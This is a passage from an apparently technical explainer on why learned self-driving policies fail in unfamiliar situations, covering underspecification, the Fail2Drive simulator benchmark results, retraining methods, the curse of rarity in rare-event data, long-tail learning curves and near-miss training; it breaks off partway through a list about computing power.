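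Separating a cause from something that merely accompanies it requires changing one while leaving the other alone. If an engineer switched the brake light on by hand, the expert would keep driving, which would show that the light was not the reason for braking. De Haan and colleagues based their remedy on this idea. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, let it act using different subsets, and kept the subset that earned the most reward. In the two control tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. In Pong, it restored the imitator's performance to the level of one that had never had the misleading input.

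The number of subsets doubles with every input, and the 30 inputs that De Haan and colleagues used for Pong allow more than a billion. They made the search manageable by assuming that each input contributes separately to the result, and they acknowledged validating the method only in simple settings. DAgger can correct the same false link, because a policy that fails to brake will produce scenes with a pedestrian and no brake light, and the expert will label them "brake". In their comparison, however, DAgger needed far more labels than their method, tens of thousands for one of the control tasks.

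### Underspecification

In Wang's experiment, relying on the car's recent path improved the network's score on the recordings, so training favoured the shortcut. In other cases, the right and wrong rules score equally well, like the sign and cone rules for closed lanes. Suppose every recording of a car following another was made at 50 km/h, and the drivers always stayed two seconds behind, which is about 28 metres at that speed. A network could learn to stay two seconds behind or to stay 28 metres behind, and both rules would give the same results in any test at 50 km/h. At 100 km/h, a car that stayed 28 metres behind would be only one second behind.

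*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on new data similar to the training data. Which model it produces can depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. These models may behave very differently when the data change.

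D'Amour and colleagues found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of medical risks. In one test they built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The models did about equally well on the mainly British population they were trained on, but their results on other people varied much more. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ranking both times, so results on the familiar population were almost useless for choosing the model that would transfer best.

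Underspecification appears to occur in driving too. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks with the same design and data but different random seeds, then tested them in dense traffic in an unfamiliar town. One hit other vehicles more often and seemed to have learned a less general rule for braking. The other crashed less but often stopped for no good reason and ran out of time. To count as underspecification, the two must also perform equally well in familiar conditions, which is likely given their identical training but not guaranteed.

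They also trained the same design twelve times. In dense traffic, the success rate could change by up to 42 per cent from one training run to another. Starting from a network that had already learned to recognise ordinary photographs reduced this variation from 23 to 4 per cent on empty streets, but only to 38 per cent in dense traffic, where general visual knowledge settled little of what the driving data left open.

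When a company updates its software with a retrained network, the new version may respond differently to unfamiliar situations, even if it gets the same test score as the old one and only the random seed changed. Some of the trust based on the old version's driving record may therefore not apply to the new one.

Adding parameters to a network does not necessarily prevent errors when the situation changes. When a network has more adjustable parameters than training examples, many settings fit those examples, and something other than the data determines which one training produces. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that two versions with the same error on familiar data could have quite different weaknesses. A small change in the inputs, chosen to harm one version, could triple that version's error and barely affect the other.

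A few hours of driving at other speeds would distinguish the two car-following rules, but a million more hours at 50 km/h would not. Developers can collect such data if they know which rules they need to tell apart. They can also run what D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests, which check directly for a required behaviour. A stress test may break results down by type of situation, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one feature of a scene and check whether the output changes as it should. Gerstenecker and colleagues' paired routes apply this last method to driving, and can expose a rule such as changing lanes whenever a cone is in view.

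If several networks have the same ordinary score, developers can keep one that also passes the stress tests, or build the required behaviour into training. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce accuracy on familiar data, because a model with the right rule may already be among those that score well. A test at 100 km/h would identify the network that stays 28 metres behind, but it would not show whether either network leaves a longer gap on ice.

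## What happens when policies are tested on situations missing from their training?

If a policy hits a car parked at an odd angle, the angle may not be the cause, because the policy might have hit a normally parked car too. A useful stress test therefore needs a familiar version of the same drive for comparison. Fail2Drive, the benchmark behind the roadworks results described earlier, has 100 pairs of routes. In each pair, one route uses only what the standard simulator offers, and the other adds or alters one thing. Gerstenecker and colleagues placed the routes in a large CARLA town with residential, industrial and rural areas, and kept them short, at 219 metres on average, to trace each failure to a single event.

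The changes belong to 17 new classes of scenario in four categories. Behavioural scenarios require behaviour that was rare or absent in training, such as following people walking along the lane. In lateral scenarios, the car has to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, or a familiar one in an unusual position. In longitudinal scenarios, it has to slow down or stop for an unfamiliar reason, such as an animal, a braking car with no brake lights or a partly covered stop sign. Robustness scenarios contain things the car should ignore, such as roadworks in the opposite lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop.

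Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned policies on the routes, with three random seeds each. They forbid training on the new scenarios or objects but allow developers to start from models pretrained on other images and text.

### How the benchmark scores a drive

The driving score is the percentage of the route that the policy completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as a collision. If a collision carried a penalty of 0.6, a car that hit something but still reached the end would score 60. The success rate is stricter, because it counts only the routes that a policy completes within the benchmark's rules. The researchers combine the driving score, DS, and the success rate, SR, in a harmonic mean:

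$$HM=\frac{2\cdot DS\cdot SR}{DS+SR}$$

On the changed routes, TransFuser++ had a driving score of 75.4 and a success rate of 61.1, for a harmonic mean of 67.5. Unlike an ordinary average, the harmonic mean is zero whenever the success rate is zero. At roadworks without a sign, TransFuser++ had a harmonic mean of 0.00, so no run succeeded, although the car may have covered much of the route.

### Results for seven policies

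On average, the policies' success rates fell by 22.8 per cent in relative terms on the changed routes. SimLingo's success rate, for example, fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent, a relative fall of 30.6 per cent.

| Policy | What it receives | Success on familiar routes (%) | Success on changed routes (%) | Relative fall in success (%) | Relative fall in harmonic mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
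| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 | 17.6 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 | 15.1 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 | 23.1 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 | 16.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions from the simulator | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 | 25.0 |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | Simulator's own data | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

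PlanT 2.0 was the best learned policy on the familiar routes, but its performance fell the most on the changed ones, where TransFuser++ overtook it. Orion's performance fell the least of the learned policies, but it also failed almost half of the familiar routes, so a small relative fall is not necessarily a good sign. The percentages mean very little for the weakest policies, such as UniAD, whose harmonic mean on the lateral routes rose by 84 per cent, but only from about 7 to 13.

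The researchers therefore limited their breakdown by category to HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, the four policies whose harmonic mean on familiar routes was above 70. Their harmonic mean fell by an average of 53.6 per cent in the behavioural scenarios, 33.6 per cent in the lateral ones and 7.2 per cent in the longitudinal ones. The smallest loss, about 4 per cent, was in the robustness scenarios, where HiP-AD improved slightly.

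These figures are not directly comparable, because the familiar routes differ in difficulty. In most longitudinal pairs, both routes require the same action, as when an animal replaces a pedestrian. In most behavioural pairs, the familiar route is an open road with no hazard. The 53.6 per cent therefore combines the effect of meeting any hazard with the effect of meeting a new one, and probably overstates the harm from novelty alone.

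### Roads with no way through

In the FullyBlocked scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road. The obstacle disappears after 60 seconds, so the car only has to stop and wait. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell the most of any policy, by 69.5 per cent, and TransFuser++'s fell the least, by 26.7 per cent. In one of TransFuser++'s collisions, its perception correctly identified a vehicle in the way, but it still planned to drive at full speed.

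PlanT 2.0 reads object positions directly from the simulator, so its collisions resulted from bad planning rather than a failure to detect objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues think it had learned to respond to the exact sizes and locations of obstacles in its training data. They also note that when the policies encountered something unfamiliar, they usually kept following the lane and had no fallback such as stopping.

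Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested a similar situation in more detail. They parked two cars on opposite sides of a CARLA road and narrowed the gap between them from 3.64 metres to zero in twelve steps. At the four narrowest gaps, which they classed as blocked, TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs and HiP-AD in 11. SimLingo never stopped. One saved version of PlanT 2.0 stopped in three runs, and two other versions never did. The policies' responses to a blocked road therefore also differ with obstacles other than Fail2Drive's trucks and hay bales.

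### A wall with a picture of a road

Another scenario puts a large wall across the road. In four of the five cases, the wall has a full-size photograph of a road on it, and in the fifth it looks like brick. The harmonic mean for each of the four stronger policies fell from about 100 to zero. In one run, SimLingo adjusted its planned path to match the road in the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle pictured there.

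The photograph does not fully explain the results, although it is an obvious explanation for a policy that uses only a camera. The harmonic mean was zero, which means that every run failed, including those at the brick wall. TransFuser++ also has lidar, which measures the distance to a surface whatever is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 does not use images at all. None of the policies had encountered a wall across the road in training, and none had learned a general rule that a car cannot drive through a solid object.

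### Roadworks with parts missing

TransFuser++ failed at roadworks when the main warning sign was missing. PlanT 2.0 depended on the traffic cones instead. When the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign in the lane, the model's harmonic mean fell from 100 to zero, even though the simulator again gave it the sign's exact position.

PlanT 2.0 also made the opposite mistake, swerving around a mailbox on the centre line although its own lane was clear. The mailbox was roughly where a cone would stand at ordinary CARLA roadworks. A policy that associates cones with changing lanes can therefore swerve for no reason, as well as fail to swerve when it should.

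TransFuser++ relied on the sign and PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones, so a developer would have to remove each in a separate test to expose both weaknesses.

The policies did even worse with entirely new obstacles. The harmonic mean was 22.78 for TransFuser++ and between 11 and 12 for the other three, even though the obstacles could be large and plainly visible. In one example, the obstacle was clearly visible in the lidar data, but TransFuser++ marked no object there. Many objects in the new scenarios came from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so the researchers doubt that unfamiliar surface textures were the main problem.

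### What carried over

The longitudinal results are the best evidence in Fail2Drive that policies can transfer what they have learned. The four policies had mostly learned to brake for pedestrians, cars and signs that looked a certain way, and they lost only 7.2 per cent when the appearance changed. Three of them handled altered stop signs as well as normal ones. SimLingo still recognised the altered signs, but its stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 per cent of runs because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

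TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose legs look a little like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes drew a pedestrian detection box around an animal's legs. Applying what was learned about pedestrians to animals is useful, but it depends on the animal's shape, and hitting a low animal can be just as dangerous.

Bulat and colleagues also found that policies can ignore a wide range of objects. They put each of 14 objects at the same spot by the road, leaving about eight metres of free space. Five learned policies drove past twelve of the objects cleanly in every run, including a dog house, a trampoline and a barbecue grill. The exceptions were a vending machine and a plastic chair. TFv6, a newer relative of TransFuser++, did not drive past the chair in two out of three runs.

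A policy that responds well to something in one situation may respond poorly to it in another. SimLingo had a harmonic mean of 98.50 on the familiar version of a route, but 19.68 when a small group of pedestrians walked ahead of it in its lane, and it collided in 87 per cent of the runs with pedestrians. Its descriptions of what it was doing often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist. SimLingo builds on a pretrained vision-language model, so general knowledge of images and text was not enough to solve the problem.

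A driving policy can need much more room at one narrow gap than at another. In tests by Bulat and colleagues, SimLingo needed 2.44 metres to pass cleanly between a vending machine and some street barriers, the least of any policy, but 3.38 metres to pass between two parked cars, the most of any policy. HiP-AD showed the opposite pattern, needing 2.85 metres at the barriers and 2.51 at the cars. A developer who measured SimLingo's safe width at the barriers and applied it to parked cars would have underestimated the space it needed by almost a metre.

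### How far the results apply

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They argue that doing well in the CARLA simulator is necessary for robustness on real roads but not sufficient. Whether it is necessary is debatable, since a policy trained on real recordings might drive well on real roads yet fail in CARLA because the images look artificial. The results are better evidence of how this kind of training can fail than of how often any commercial vehicle would fail.

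The policies are also small. SimLingo uses a vision-language model with about a billion parameters, and HiP-AD has about 97 million, according to *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Commercial systems are almost certainly much larger. SimLingo and TransFuser++ learned by imitating an earlier version of the rule-based expert in CARLA, whereas companies can use large collections of real driving data. That data may well include deer, unsigned roadworks and blocked streets, in which case Fail2Drive's changes would not be new to the companies' systems.

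Results for individual scenarios rest on few routes because the 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, about six in each. CARLA also adds noise. When Bulat and colleagues ran one route five times with the same random seed, they got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics diverged. A fall from 100 to zero is too large to dismiss as noise, but noise could explain a difference of a few points between two policies.

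The rule-based expert lost only 1.7 per cent, but the researchers had extended it to cover the new scenarios, to check that each one was solvable. The learned policies had no such help, so the expert's small loss does not show that hand-written rules generalise better than neural networks. Rules can also fail in situations that their writers did not foresee. When Bulat and colleagues tested the expert on scenarios of their own, it hit a vending machine at the edge of the lane in all 36 runs, although there was always enough room to pass. HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 of 36.

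Researchers had already tested planners on rare cases with interPlan, a benchmark that Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues published in 2024. Gerstenecker and colleagues describe it as adding safety-critical interactions to closed-loop tests of planners. The planners it tests do not work from sensor data. As with PlanT 2.0, this makes it easier to attribute a failure to planning, but a good result would not show that a complete system could detect the hazard. Fail2Drive can test everything from the camera to the steering, and its matched routes show how much of a poor score was present before the change.

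### Attempts to improve the scores

Zhong and colleagues improved SimLingo by retraining it on situations its own driving had led to. In their method, RoG-DAgger, SimLingo drives ordinary CARLA training routes until a rule-based expert takes over. The expert takes over after an infraction in one set of runs, and shortly before a collision would become unavoidable in another. To estimate when that would be, the software predicts the motion of the car and nearby road users over a short period and checks whether any of a set of manoeuvres would still avoid the crash.

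These predictions also showed that the expert's own plan would still have led to a collision in about 30 per cent of the recorded moments before one. The original expert mostly responded to danger by braking along a fixed path, so Zhong and colleagues let it move the path sideways by up to three metres as well. They also hid from the expert any road users outside SimLingo's camera view, so that SimLingo would not have to copy reactions to things it could not see.

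The new expert drove worse than the original, partly because it could observe less of its surroundings, but training with it produced a better policy. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of familiar CARLA scenarios, SimLingo's success rate was 73.5 per cent after RoG-DAgger, which used the new expert, and 66.7 per cent after a more conventional version of DAgger with the original expert. The two versions also differed in when the expert took over, so the choice of expert may not explain the whole gap.

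On Fail2Drive's changed routes, RoG-DAgger raised the success rate from 55 to 66 per cent, while success on the familiar routes stayed almost the same. Most of the gain came from the behavioural scenarios, where the harmonic mean rose from 31.2 to 62.0. The retrained policy succeeded in 80 per cent of runs on fully blocked roads, although the retraining routes did not include that scenario. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it had learned more generally to slow down when something blocks its path. If so, that was not always enough, because the policy succeeded in only 20 per cent of runs at the wall.

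The retrained policy was also worse at ignoring irrelevant objects, and its harmonic mean in the robustness scenarios fell from 86.8 to 80.7. The researchers suspect that it became too cautious near unusual roadworks and ran out of time. They had also replaced SimLingo's vision-language model with a newer one and compared the result with the original SimLingo's published scores, so the retraining may not be the only cause of the differences. The replacement made little difference on Bench2Drive, but it could have made more on unfamiliar scenes.

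BLUE, Ling and colleagues' method, controls when SimLingo generates text. By default, SimLingo writes a short piece of reasoning before each action. On Bench2Drive, the researchers found that this improved the driving on 14.5 per cent of routes, made it worse on 23.6 per cent and had no clear effect on the rest. They ran SimLingo repeatedly on about 400 training routes, with and without the text, and labelled the places where the text helped. They then left SimLingo unchanged and trained a very small network to predict from its internal state, at each moment, whether it should generate text or act directly.

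BLUE raised SimLingo's success rate from 79.3 to 84.0 per cent on the familiar routes and from 55 to 59 per cent on the changed routes, so its relative fall on the changed routes barely shrank. RoG-DAgger did make SimLingo less sensitive to unfamiliar situations, perhaps because it gave the model new experience of dangerous situations.

Ling and colleagues also list results for several newer policies, and *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports the highest score of those compared here:

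| Policy | Success on familiar routes (%) | Success on changed routes (%) | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| SimLingo with BLUE | 84.0 | 59.0 | 29.8 |
| AlignDrive | 75.7 | 62.7 | 17.2 |
| SimLingo after RoG-DAgger | 80.0 | 66.0 | 17.5 |
| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 | 17.6 |
| TFv6 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 24.3 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | 21.1 |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3 | 85.3 | 10.5 |

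TFv6 and BridgeDrive succeed on far more of the changed routes than any of the original seven policies, and they also do much better on the familiar routes. But their success rates still fall by between a fifth and a quarter when the situation changes.

AutoAgent0 leaves the driving policy unchanged and adds software that checks each planned path against fixed rules. If a path fails, the software looks for another manoeuvre, such as waiting, going around the obstacle or reversing. A general-purpose vision-language model helps to choose the manoeuvre, and choosing currently takes seconds. The system also has newly trained detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, so the improvement may not come from the checks alone. In a version with a different policy, perfect information about the scene raised average success across both kinds of route from 83.4 to 90.3 per cent. Perception errors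 therefore cause some of the failures, but PlanT 2.0 shows that planning can fail even without them.

The rules forbid training on Fail2Drive's scenarios, but developers can still design a system with those scenarios in mind, so later tests are a useful check. BridgeDrive has the best result of any policy working alone, yet it never stopped when Bulat and colleagues ran it 12 times at a blocked gap between parked cars. In their tests it pushed one of the cars as far as 55 metres.

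The usual driving score can even reward this behaviour. SimLingo drove on and hit the cars in all 12 runs, yet its average score of 52.2 was higher than that of any policy that always stopped, because it completed more of the route. Fail2Drive largely avoids this problem on blocked roads by removing the obstacle after a minute. Bulat and colleagues instead measured how often a policy passed cleanly when there was room and how often it stopped when there was not, weighting the two equally. They applied this measure to the parked cars and to left turns across oncoming traffic. A policy that always stopped would score 0.50. The best learned policy, TFv6, scored 0.60, and BridgeDrive scored 0.26.

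TransFuser++ stopped every time the parked cars left no room, but it did not wait at any of 29 left turns where the gaps between oncoming cars were too short to cross safely.

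## Why are rare dangerous situations so hard to learn from?

Zhong and colleagues improved SimLingo by retraining it on dangerous situations, which a simulator can produce on demand but which are much rarer on real roads. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) points out that most ordinary driving logs, including the widely used nuScenes, nuPlan and Waymo Open Motion datasets, contain only safe driving. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Laura Major, who runs the driverless-taxi company Motional, said less than 1 per cent of the data its fleet collects is helpful.

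The shortage also gets worse as the driving gets better. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Liu, Yan and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and found 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. At that rate, a million miles would give its developers about 3,000 crashes to learn from. American drivers average about 1.9 crashes per million miles, according to Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), so a system that drove as well as the average American would provide about two.

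### The curse of rarity

Safety-critical events are rare and depend on many variables, including the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby, so most available data contain very little information about them. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University call this problem the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024).

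The theorem concerns the signal a network learns from. For each training example, the software calculates how much to raise or lower each of the network's parameters. It then averages these adjustments over a batch of examples and applies the result. Examples differ, so the average varies from batch to batch. Variance measures this noise, and averaging over n examples divides the variance by n.

For a single parameter, let Y be the adjustment from one randomly chosen example, μ the average of Y over all driving, and p the share of examples that are safety-critical. The software could estimate μ by averaging Y over all n examples, or it could set Y to zero for every ordinary example and then average over the same n.

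Liu and Feng first assume that ordinary driving contributes nothing on average, because its upward and downward adjustments cancel out. Both methods then give the right answer on average. Their variances, before dividing by n, are

$$V_{\text{all}}=E[Y^2]-\mu^2,\qquad V_{\text{crit}}=E[Y^2\,1_B]-\mu^2$$

Here E is the average over all driving, and 1_B is 1 for a critical example and 0 for an ordinary one. The second variance cannot be larger than the first because it leaves out the squared adjustments from ordinary driving.

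To find out how much smaller it is, Liu and Feng also assume that the squared adjustments are as large, on average, for ordinary examples as for critical ones. Critical examples then account for a share p of the total, so E[Y²1_B] = pE[Y²], and

$$V_{\text{crit}}=p\,E[Y^2]-\mu^2\;\le\;p\,\big(E[Y^2]-\mu^2\big)=p\,V_{\text{all}}$$

The inequality holds because p is at most 1, so subtracting all of μ² removes at least as much as subtracting pμ². Dividing both sides by p gives the theorem:

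$$V_{\text{all}}\;\ge\;\frac{V_{\text{crit}}}{p}=10^{r}\,V_{\text{crit}},\qquad r=-\log_{10}p$$

Liu and Feng use r for the rarity of critical events. If one example in a million is critical, r is 6, and using all the data produces at least a million times as much noise as using only the critical examples.

Suppose one example in a million is critical. Each critical example raises a parameter by 1, and ordinary examples raise or lower it by 1 with equal probability. The true signal, which is the expected change per example, is then one millionth. If the software averages a million examples, the typical error (the standard deviation) is one thousandth, or a thousand times the signal. The parameter is therefore almost as likely to move the wrong way as the right way. If the software instead counts every ordinary example as zero, the typical error falls to about one millionth, the same size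 as the signal. It would need a trillion examples to get an equally good estimate from all the data.

An event that is ten times as rare multiplies the ratio by ten. Liu and Feng describe the noise as growing exponentially with rarity because r is a logarithm. The theorem gives only the ratio between two levels of noise. In the simple case above, the noise from all the data barely changes as critical examples become rarer, while the signal shrinks. The noise itself grows only if the noise from critical examples does not shrink as fast as those examples become rarer. Liu and Feng expect this, but it does not happen in the simple case. The signal becomes harder to detect whether or not the noise grows.

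### When the assumptions fail

The first assumption suits Liu and Feng's task of training simulated traffic to challenge an automated vehicle, because ordinary driving contains almost no information about how to do that. But a network learning to drive learns a lot from ordinary traffic, including how to stay in a lane and what a pedestrian looks like. If its developers discarded those examples, they would reduce the noise but also change what the network learned. For example, a policy trained only on emergencies might brake all the time.

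The second assumption is most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random and the network is as wrong about ordinary scenes as about dangerous ones. Later, the network predicts ordinary driving well, so ordinary examples produce much smaller adjustments than surprising ones, which can greatly weaken the curse. If critical examples are one in a million but produce adjustments ten times as large, using all the data multiplies the noise by about 10,000 instead of a million. If the adjustments are a thousand times as large, the noise only doubles.

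A driving policy therefore tends to meet the two assumptions at different times. Early in training, the adjustments are similar in size, but the policy still has much to learn from ordinary driving. By the time it has less to learn, the adjustments differ in size. Liu and Feng acknowledge that neither assumption needs to hold exactly, and that the noise still rises sharply if ordinary driving contributes very little. But the factor of a million applies to an idealised case and does not measure how much more data a commercial developer needs.

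Developers who want to concentrate on the critical examples have to find them first. Motional built a machine-learning system called Omnitag to replace manual searches of its data. Tesla has proposed a "shadow mode" to find moments when the software would act differently from the human driver, although Liu and Feng found no details of it in the literature. Standard methods for uneven datasets usually handle common categories that are up to 1,000 times as frequent as rare ones, but in safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million. Some dangers arise only from a long run of perception errors, which is much rarer than a single error.

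### Rare events and the long tail

People often use "long tail" to mean that dangerous events are rare. Liu and Feng argue that the shape of the distribution is not essential to the problem. Their theorem supports this for training noise, because it depends on the total share of critical examples and not on how many kinds there are. If one example in a million is critical, the theorem gives the same result whether every critical example involves a child running out from behind a parked car or no two are alike.

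The number of kinds of danger matters a great deal for transfer to new situations. A developer who searches enough recordings will eventually have plenty of examples of a single kind, but if there are very many kinds, even a perfect search of past recordings will miss some that the car will meet next. *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, by the data-software company Voxel51, illustrates this variety with SearchAD, a dataset of 90 rare categories that has about 125,000 labelled examples of traffic cones but only 32 of firefighters, 14 of donkeys and 6 of medical personnel.

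A simple model shows how slowly a developer might exhaust such a tail. Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) studies an idealised learner that handles anything it has seen once and fails on everything else. To apply it to driving, rank the types of situation from most to least common, and suppose that the type at rank k has a frequency of

$$p_k=c\,k^{-(1+a)}$$

This is a version of Zipf's law, which describes how often different words occur in a text. The constant c makes the frequencies add up to 1, and a smaller value of a puts more of the driving into rare types.

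After n situations, the learner will probably have met the types with a frequency above 1/n and missed most of the rarer ones. The boundary is at the rank where p_k = 1/n, which is k = (cn)^{1/(1+a)}. Adding up the frequencies beyond any rank k gives a total roughly proportional to k^{-a}. The share of driving that falls in unseen types is therefore

$$U(n)\;\propto\;n^{-a/(1+a)}$$

Halving the unseen share takes 2^{(1+a)/a} times as much data, which is 4 times as much for a = 1 and 8 times for a = 0.5. A tenfold reduction takes 100 times as much data for a = 1 and 1,000 times for a = 0.5. To halve the unseen share, Baniodeh and colleagues would have to expand their 447,000 hours of recorded driving to about 1.8 million hours if a is 1, or to about 3.6 million if a is 0.5.

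Nobody knows the value of *a* for driving, and it depends on how finely situations are divided into types. SearchAD's counts cannot determine its value, because they cover objects in categories chosen for their rarity, and the same object can appear in both easy and dangerous situations. Researchers have fitted similar curves to the errors of real driving models, but those errors are averages over whole datasets, and unseen types of situation may contribute very little to them.

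In the model, the learner never transfers anything between types. This is too pessimistic, because some CARLA policies braked for animals after training only on pedestrians. The learner also needs only one example of each type, which is too optimistic, because Liu and Feng's theorem suggests that one example among millions may have almost no effect on a real network.

### Why fixing known failures may not be enough

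Developers often improve a system by driving it and fixing the failures they find. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may never make a vehicle safe enough if most surprises are of kinds not seen before.

Imagine two cities in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The first city has 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. A company's cars drive a billion miles in each city, and once they meet a kind of surprise, the company permanently fixes how they respond to it.

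In the first city, the company meets each kind of surprise about ten times and almost certainly fixes them all. In the second, it also meets about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, and 99 per cent of the kinds remain unfixed. The average distance between surprises there rises only from 1 million miles to about 1.01 million. The company did the same amount of driving and repair work in both cities, and its crash record before the repairs was the same.

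The company could tell the cities apart by counting repeats. A thousand surprises in the first city would include only 100 kinds, while a thousand in the second would include about 995. Waymo's published failures include both repeats and new kinds. The National Law Review's *New Study Finds Waymo Vehicles Crash Far Less Than Human Drivers* lists problems with school buses, flooded roads, construction zones and a power cut. Austin's school district alone documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses. A failure that common is worth fixing, even if there are many rarer kinds. A handful of recalls is too few to estimate how many rarer kinds there are.

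Koopman's argument is strongest if every surprise needs its own fix, but one change can sometimes fix many related situations. After retraining, SimLingo usually stopped at fully blocked roads, although it had seen none on the retraining routes. If a policy learns to slow down for anything solid in its path, it doesn't need separate fixes for the mattress, the ladder and thousands of other objects. What matters is how many kinds of situation the policy handles differently, which may be far fewer than a person could list.

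### Learning from near misses

A policy can also learn how to deal with danger from near misses. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, Liu said that near misses occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing. If one example in a billion is a crash, counting near misses as critical too raises the share of critical examples to about one in a million. Under the theorem's assumptions, this lowers the minimum ratio between the two noise levels from a billion to about a million.

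Near misses also contain information that crashes lack. In their 2022 paper, Liu and Feng argue that training to reduce crashes needs both penalties for crashing and rewards for avoiding a crash. Suppose a van pulls out and the car brakes hard but hits it anyway. If developers train the policy only on crashes, it may be penalized for braking, even though braking was right but came too late. Cases in which the car braked earlier and stopped in time provide the missing comparison. Liu and Feng add that a recording of a crash may begin with ordinary driving, so developers should not treat all of it as critical.

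*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) describes training an automated vehicle together with a simulated car that learns to cause near misses and becomes more aggressive as training goes on. The researchers designed the rewards so that the vehicle could learn from collisions as well as from safe drives, and they report that its driving improved significantly.

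In the more recent study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, the Michigan group and researchers from Tsinghua University combined near misses with crashes. They generated near misses in simulation and prioritized them in training, according to the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*. They then tested the approach at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles. Both university announcements report a 90 per cent improvement in the vehicle's safety performance, although a picture caption in one gives the figure as "up to 90%".

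The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret because neither announcement gives a baseline or defines the measure, which could be crashes per mile, failures in a set of test scenarios or something else. If a system as crash-prone as Autoware.Universe cut its crashes per mile by 90 per cent, it would still crash about 100 times as often as people do. The same reduction in a system that already matched human drivers would be a major advance.

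The announcements also do not compare the test situations with those in training. A large improvement on familiar kinds of near miss would show that the method makes better use of simulated driving, but not that the vehicle had learned to handle new kinds. Even with a thousand times as many near misses, the vehicle encounters only the dangers that the simulator can produce. If the simulator has no floods, the vehicle can have millions of near misses in training without encountering deep water.

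### The seesaw problem

A fix can also fail to generalise, or make the policy worse in other situations. Liu calls this the seesaw problem. Developers find a failure, simulate variations of it and train the policy until it handles them, but later an unexpected side of the same problem appears, or an entirely new one. University of Michigan Engineering presents this as a reason to change the training data rather than design a new network each time, which would be too slow and expensive.

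The second failure Liu describes may have existed before the retraining and gone unnoticed because the situation was rare, as in Koopman's argument, or the retraining may have caused it. Developers can distinguish these possibilities by running the old and new versions of the policy several times in the same situation. If both usually fail, the retraining did not create the problem, but if only the new version fails, it probably did.

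Retraining can cause a new failure because the same parameters affect many decisions. Suppose a policy brakes when it judges an obstacle to be likely enough. Training it on unfamiliar animals may make it brake at a lower level of certainty, so it stops for more animals but also for more plastic bags. A network that could distinguish animals from bags would not have to make this trade-off. When training has settled, the average adjustment to each parameter is close to zero, but ordinary and critical examples may still be pushing it in opposite directions. If developers then give the critical examples more weight, the parameter moves and ordinary driving can suffer. Liu and Feng's theorem assumes that ordinary driving contributes zero to the training signal, which is not true in this case.

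SimLingo's results after RoG-DAgger may be an example of this trade-off. The policy improved greatly in the behavioural scenarios but became slightly worse at ignoring irrelevant objects, though the change of vision-language model may have contributed to both. Liu gives no figures for how often a repair causes a new failure in his group's systems.

A developer who tests a new version only on the failure it was meant to fix would miss this kind of damage. Repeating all the earlier tests would reveal it, but only in situations the developer already knows about.

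Developers can also try to keep the car out of danger. Liu and Feng suggest combining learned policies with formal methods, which use a mathematical model of the car and its surroundings to rule out unsafe actions. This could lead to more defensive driving. A car that slows before a hidden crossing, for example, has less need for a perfect emergency manoeuvre. But formal methods rely on assumptions about how the world behaves, and rare events make those assumptions hard to check. Liu and Feng also suggest roadside sensors that could warn a car about things it cannot see, although they note that the extra information can arrive late and sometimes makes decisions worse.

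## Does more computing power let a policy handle more complex situations?

A network that can tell a deer from a plastic bag does not have to choose between hitting deer and braking for bags. Supporters of larger networks expect more computing power to bring many more distinctions of this kind. Their case, the compute argument, has four steps:

1. A safe decision depends in some definite way on what the vehicle senses. In mathematical terms, it is a function of finite complexity.
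2. A larger network can represent more complex functions than a smaller one.
3. The computing power available for training and running networks keeps growing.
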